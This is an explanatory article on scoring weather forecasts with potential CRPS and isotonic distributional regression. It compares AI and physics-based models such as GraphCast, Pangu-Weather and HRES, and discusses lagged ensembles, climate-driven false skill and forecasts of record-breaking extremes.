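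For bell-shaped data, PC is closely related to the correlation. If forecast and outcome are jointly Gaussian with a positive correlation $r$, and the outcome has standard deviation $\sigma$, a large sample gives

$$\mathrm{PC} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{\pi}}, \qquad \text{PC skill} = 1 - \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

PC is then 0.56 times the RMSE that remains after the best linear correction, and it ranks models at a grid point in the same order as the correlation does. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a skill of 0.40, and a correlation of 0.6 to a skill of 0.20. PC can add information to the correlation when the relation between forecast and outcome is curved, or when the uncertainty changes with the forecast value.

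### Why a score needs a stated target

The four simulated forecasts in the previous section contain the same information, and ACC and CPA hardly distinguish them. Other scores show why they are hard to rank as issued:

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss, 90% | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean outcome for that state | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
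| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The quantile loss is 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it is below, which suits someone for whom under-forecasting is nine times as bad as over-forecasting. The mean has the lowest RMSE, the median has the lowest absolute error, and the 90th percentile has the lowest quantile loss. The 90th percentile has the worst RMSE of the four, even though its forecaster knew as much about the weather as the others.

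A request for "the best forecast" is therefore incomplete. Forecasters need to know in advance whether to issue a mean, a median or some other percentile, or which score will be used to evaluate their forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues consider announcing this better in principle than using PC. They recommend PC when announcing a target would be unfair, for example when developers can train an AI model on the chosen score but cannot do the same with a physics-based model.

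Unlike CPA, PC depends on how the outcome is expressed. Scoring the same forecasts against the square of the outcome gave a PC of 118 in squared units and lowered their PC skill from 0.324 to 0.212.

### The ranking for 2020

For WeatherBench 2, Gneiting and colleagues fitted IDR separately for each model, variable, lead time and grid point, using about 730 forecasts from 2020 for each fit. They then calculated the area-weighted average of PC over the globe. In the cleanest comparison, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES all start from ECMWF's operational analysis and are verified against it.

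GraphCast had the lowest PC for all three variables at lead times of one, three, five, seven and ten days. Pangu-Weather was generally second for pressure and wind, and HRES was second for temperature. For temperature, PC was about 0.2 K one day ahead and less than 1 K ten days ahead. Three years of model development had reversed the result of WeatherBench 1, in which HRES was far ahead of the neural network.

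Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that Google DeepMind fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. The model was therefore trained on the same weather it was tested on, and nobody knows how much this helped its scores.

Another version of GraphCast, which starts from ERA5 and was trained on data that ended in 2019, avoids the problem. Gneiting and colleagues compared this version and Pangu-Weather, also started from ERA5, with HRES, using first ERA5 and then the operational analysis as the truth. For pressure and wind, GraphCast generally ranked first, Pangu-Weather second and HRES third in both comparisons, and tests at individual grid points supported this order. GraphCast's lead on these variables therefore doesn't depend on the fine-tuned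 version.

For temperature, the models' ranking depends on which analysis is used as the truth, and at very many grid points the differences involving HRES are not statistically significant. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that the different starting analyses hide real differences between the models. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning data could also explain why GraphCast clearly led on temperature only in the first comparison. A test on a later year would distinguish between the two explanations.

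The starting analysis matters, partly because ERA5 draws on later observations. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the versions started from ERA5 did better than those started from the operational analysis, most clearly for GraphCast's one-day temperature forecasts. When they were scored against the operational analysis, neither starting point was consistently better. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared 2024 forecasts in which the German weather service's physics-based model had larger errors than ECMWF's when each started from its own analysis. When both started from ECMWF's analysis, their RMSEs for 500 hPa temperature were indistinguishable.

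Judged by PC, WeatherBench 2's practice of verifying each model against its own analysis seems a reasonable compromise. Gneiting and colleagues compared the skill of the two versions of each AI model, each against its own analysis, in 30 cases. The two versions differed most for Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecasts, scoring 0.843 and 0.865, and by no more than 0.018 in every other case, though differences of that size can still decide a close ranking.

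### Lagged ensembles and a closer race

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, had already proposed another way to give single-valued models a probability score. They group forecasts for the same moment that started at different times into a lagged ensemble. Each ensemble has nine members, started 12 hours apart from 48 hours before the nominal starting time to 48 hours after it. Four members start after the nominal time, so nobody could use such an ensemble for a real forecast, but anyone can build one from an archive.

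They applied the method to forecasts from January to October 2018. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had a lower RMSE than HRES when scored as single forecasts of Z500 and 850 hPa temperature, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three models nearly tied on CRPS when scored as lagged ensembles, and Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for Z500 at many lead times.

Brenowitz and colleagues traced the difference to training. They trained versions of another AI model on forecasts of increasing length, from 6 hours to 3 days. Longer training lowered the RMSE of single forecasts considerably but improved the CRPS of the lagged ensembles much less. The forecasts had become smoother and more alike, so averaging them helped less.

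GraphCast won clearly under PC but nearly tied under lagged ensembles. The two studies used different variables and years, but the methods would probably give different results anyway. IDR works at one grid point at a time. It can learn that a model often misplaces storms and widen the distribution, but it can't average over the places where a storm might have gone, which a network trained on squared error learns to do approximately.

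In the ideal ensemble from the section on WeatherBench 2, each member has a correlation of R with the truth, and the mean of a large ensemble has a correlation of √R. So by the Gaussian formula, a member's PC is √(1 + R) times that of the mean.

| Correlation of a member with the truth (R) | Reduction in RMSE from averaging | Reduction in PC from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 18% |
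| 0.2 | 29% | 9% |

The members and their mean come from the same model, yet the mean has a clearly better PC. PC therefore removes only part of the advantage that a smooth forecast has over a realistic one, and what remains is largest while forecasts are still accurate. That advantage is real for someone who wants the most informative single number for one place, but it is misleading for a centre that wants to know which model would make the better ensemble, because the centre would average the physics-based forecasts too. Comparing lagged ensembles comes closer to showing which model that is.

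Lagged ensembles also have drawbacks. Some members have a much shorter lead time than the nominal one, which makes the ensemble look too good, and someone has to choose the number of members and the interval between them. Gneiting and colleagues also argue that PC is the better guide to how a real ensemble would perform. For HRES, PC was very close to the mean CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble. It was somewhat lower on day 1, probably because IDR uses the outcomes themselves, and higher on days 7 and 10, when the ensemble's extra information about the uncertainty of each situation becomes more valuable.

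Gneiting and colleagues support this argument with correlations close to 1, much higher than those Brenowitz and colleagues found for the lagged ensembles. But the two sets of correlations measure different things. Gneiting and colleagues compared grid points, and almost any error measure in pascals is large where pressure varies a lot and small in the tropics. Brenowitz and colleagues used a harder test, comparing global averages on different dates. The similar size of PC and the ensemble's CRPS is better evidence for the argument than the correlations are.

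### Recalibration with the answers in hand

IDR is fitted to the same outcomes that PC then uses for scoring. In the five-day rain example, forecast A would therefore get a perfect PC of 0 mm, and forecast B would get 0.67 mm. With a few hundred forecasts, the benefit of hindsight is much smaller, but PC still can't be higher than the mean CRPS that IDR would achieve on the same forecasts if it were fitted to other years.

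To test how well recalibration works on new forecasts, Biegert and colleagues fitted IDR to Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to those from 2020. They counted only the part of the CRPS for values above the 99th percentile or below the 1st. The scores were worse than when IDR was fitted to 2020 itself, by more than the gap between the two models. For pressure one day ahead, they were about six times as high. Both models' scores worsened by similar amounts, so their order stayed largely the same. PC thus seems more reliable for ranking models than for estimating the error a user will face. The test excluded GraphCast because WeatherBench 2 lacks its forecasts for part of 2018–2019.

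Recalibration on past data can also help an AI model. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared wind speed forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles at more than 9,000 weather stations from September to November 2025. Before recalibration, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% higher (worse) than the physics-based ensemble's at all lead times. They then recalibrated both ensembles on data from the preceding 60 days, using two methods other than IDR. With the simpler method, the physics-based ensemble remained significantly better only up to day 4 and on day 15. Some of its original lead may have come from its finer grid, 9 km against about 30 km for the AI ensemble.

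### False skill from mixed climates

The reference distribution in the PC skill score contains all the outcomes of the year, so predicting the season correctly raises a forecast's score, as it does under CPA on raw temperatures. Suppose a year has only two seasons, a winter averaging 0 °C and a summer averaging 20 °C, each with a standard deviation of 3 K. The reference has a CRPS of 5.8 K. A forecast based only on the season has a PC of 1.7 K and so a skill of 0.71, despite containing no information about the day's weather. A forecast whose anomalies also have a correlation of 0.6 with the observed ones has a skill of 0.77, but its skill relative to the seasonal forecast is only 0.20.

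Pooling places with different climates would create false skill in the same way. Gneiting and colleagues avoid this by fitting each grid point separately, and they add a climatology that varies through the year as a stricter reference. Compared with that climatology, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES still had skill for pressure ten days ahead, but their skill for temperature and wind disappeared at about ten days.

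The stricter reference corrects the skill score but not PC itself, because IDR still works on raw values from the whole year. It gives a forecast of 10 °C the same distribution in April as in October. If a model is too warm in spring and too cold in autumn, IDR can't correct both errors. As with CPA, damping can also change the order of raw temperatures. Subtracting a seasonal climatology before fitting IDR would address both problems.

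PC also doesn't test whether a forecast is physically possible. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues mention AI forecasts with negative rainfall. IDR would treat these as the lowest forecast values and turn them into a high chance of dry weather. Because PC scores each variable, place and lead time separately, it also can't detect winds that don't fit the pressure field. Gneiting and colleagues recommend other tests for such questions.

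### Record-breaking weather

A dispute in 2026 shows how much a potential score can differ from a score for forecasts as issued. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that HRES did better than AI models when records were broken. Biegert and colleagues responded with a weighted PC, which integrates the CRPS only over values beyond a threshold, such as the previous record for the month. On this measure, the version of GraphCast started from ERA5 beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time in forecasts for 2020, checked against ERA5.

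Both results can be right. Zhang and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record occurred. This favours models that forecast extremes often, because their false alarms aren't counted. A smooth model rarely forecasts a record, so it does badly on this test. But if its moderately high values often come before records, IDR can use that relationship to recalibrate the forecasts, which improves the model's weighted PC.

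The credit a model gets after recalibration is hard to use for warnings, because IDR gives no probability to values outside the outcomes it was fitted to. If it were fitted to past years, it would rule out every new record, and all models would get the same score for records. A forecaster would need a method that can extrapolate.

The differences between models were also small at individual places. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28% of cases, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%, but in about 97% of cases no model was significantly better than all the others.

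Biegert and colleagues also compare the models for 2022, after GraphCast's fine-tuning period, with all models started from the same analysis. HRES had the best weighted PC for record heat, cold and wind at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. In the corresponding comparison for 2020, the fine-tuned GraphCast generally beat HRES on records. The change may reflect only the different year, but it is also what one would expect if GraphCast had benefited from seeing the 2020 data.
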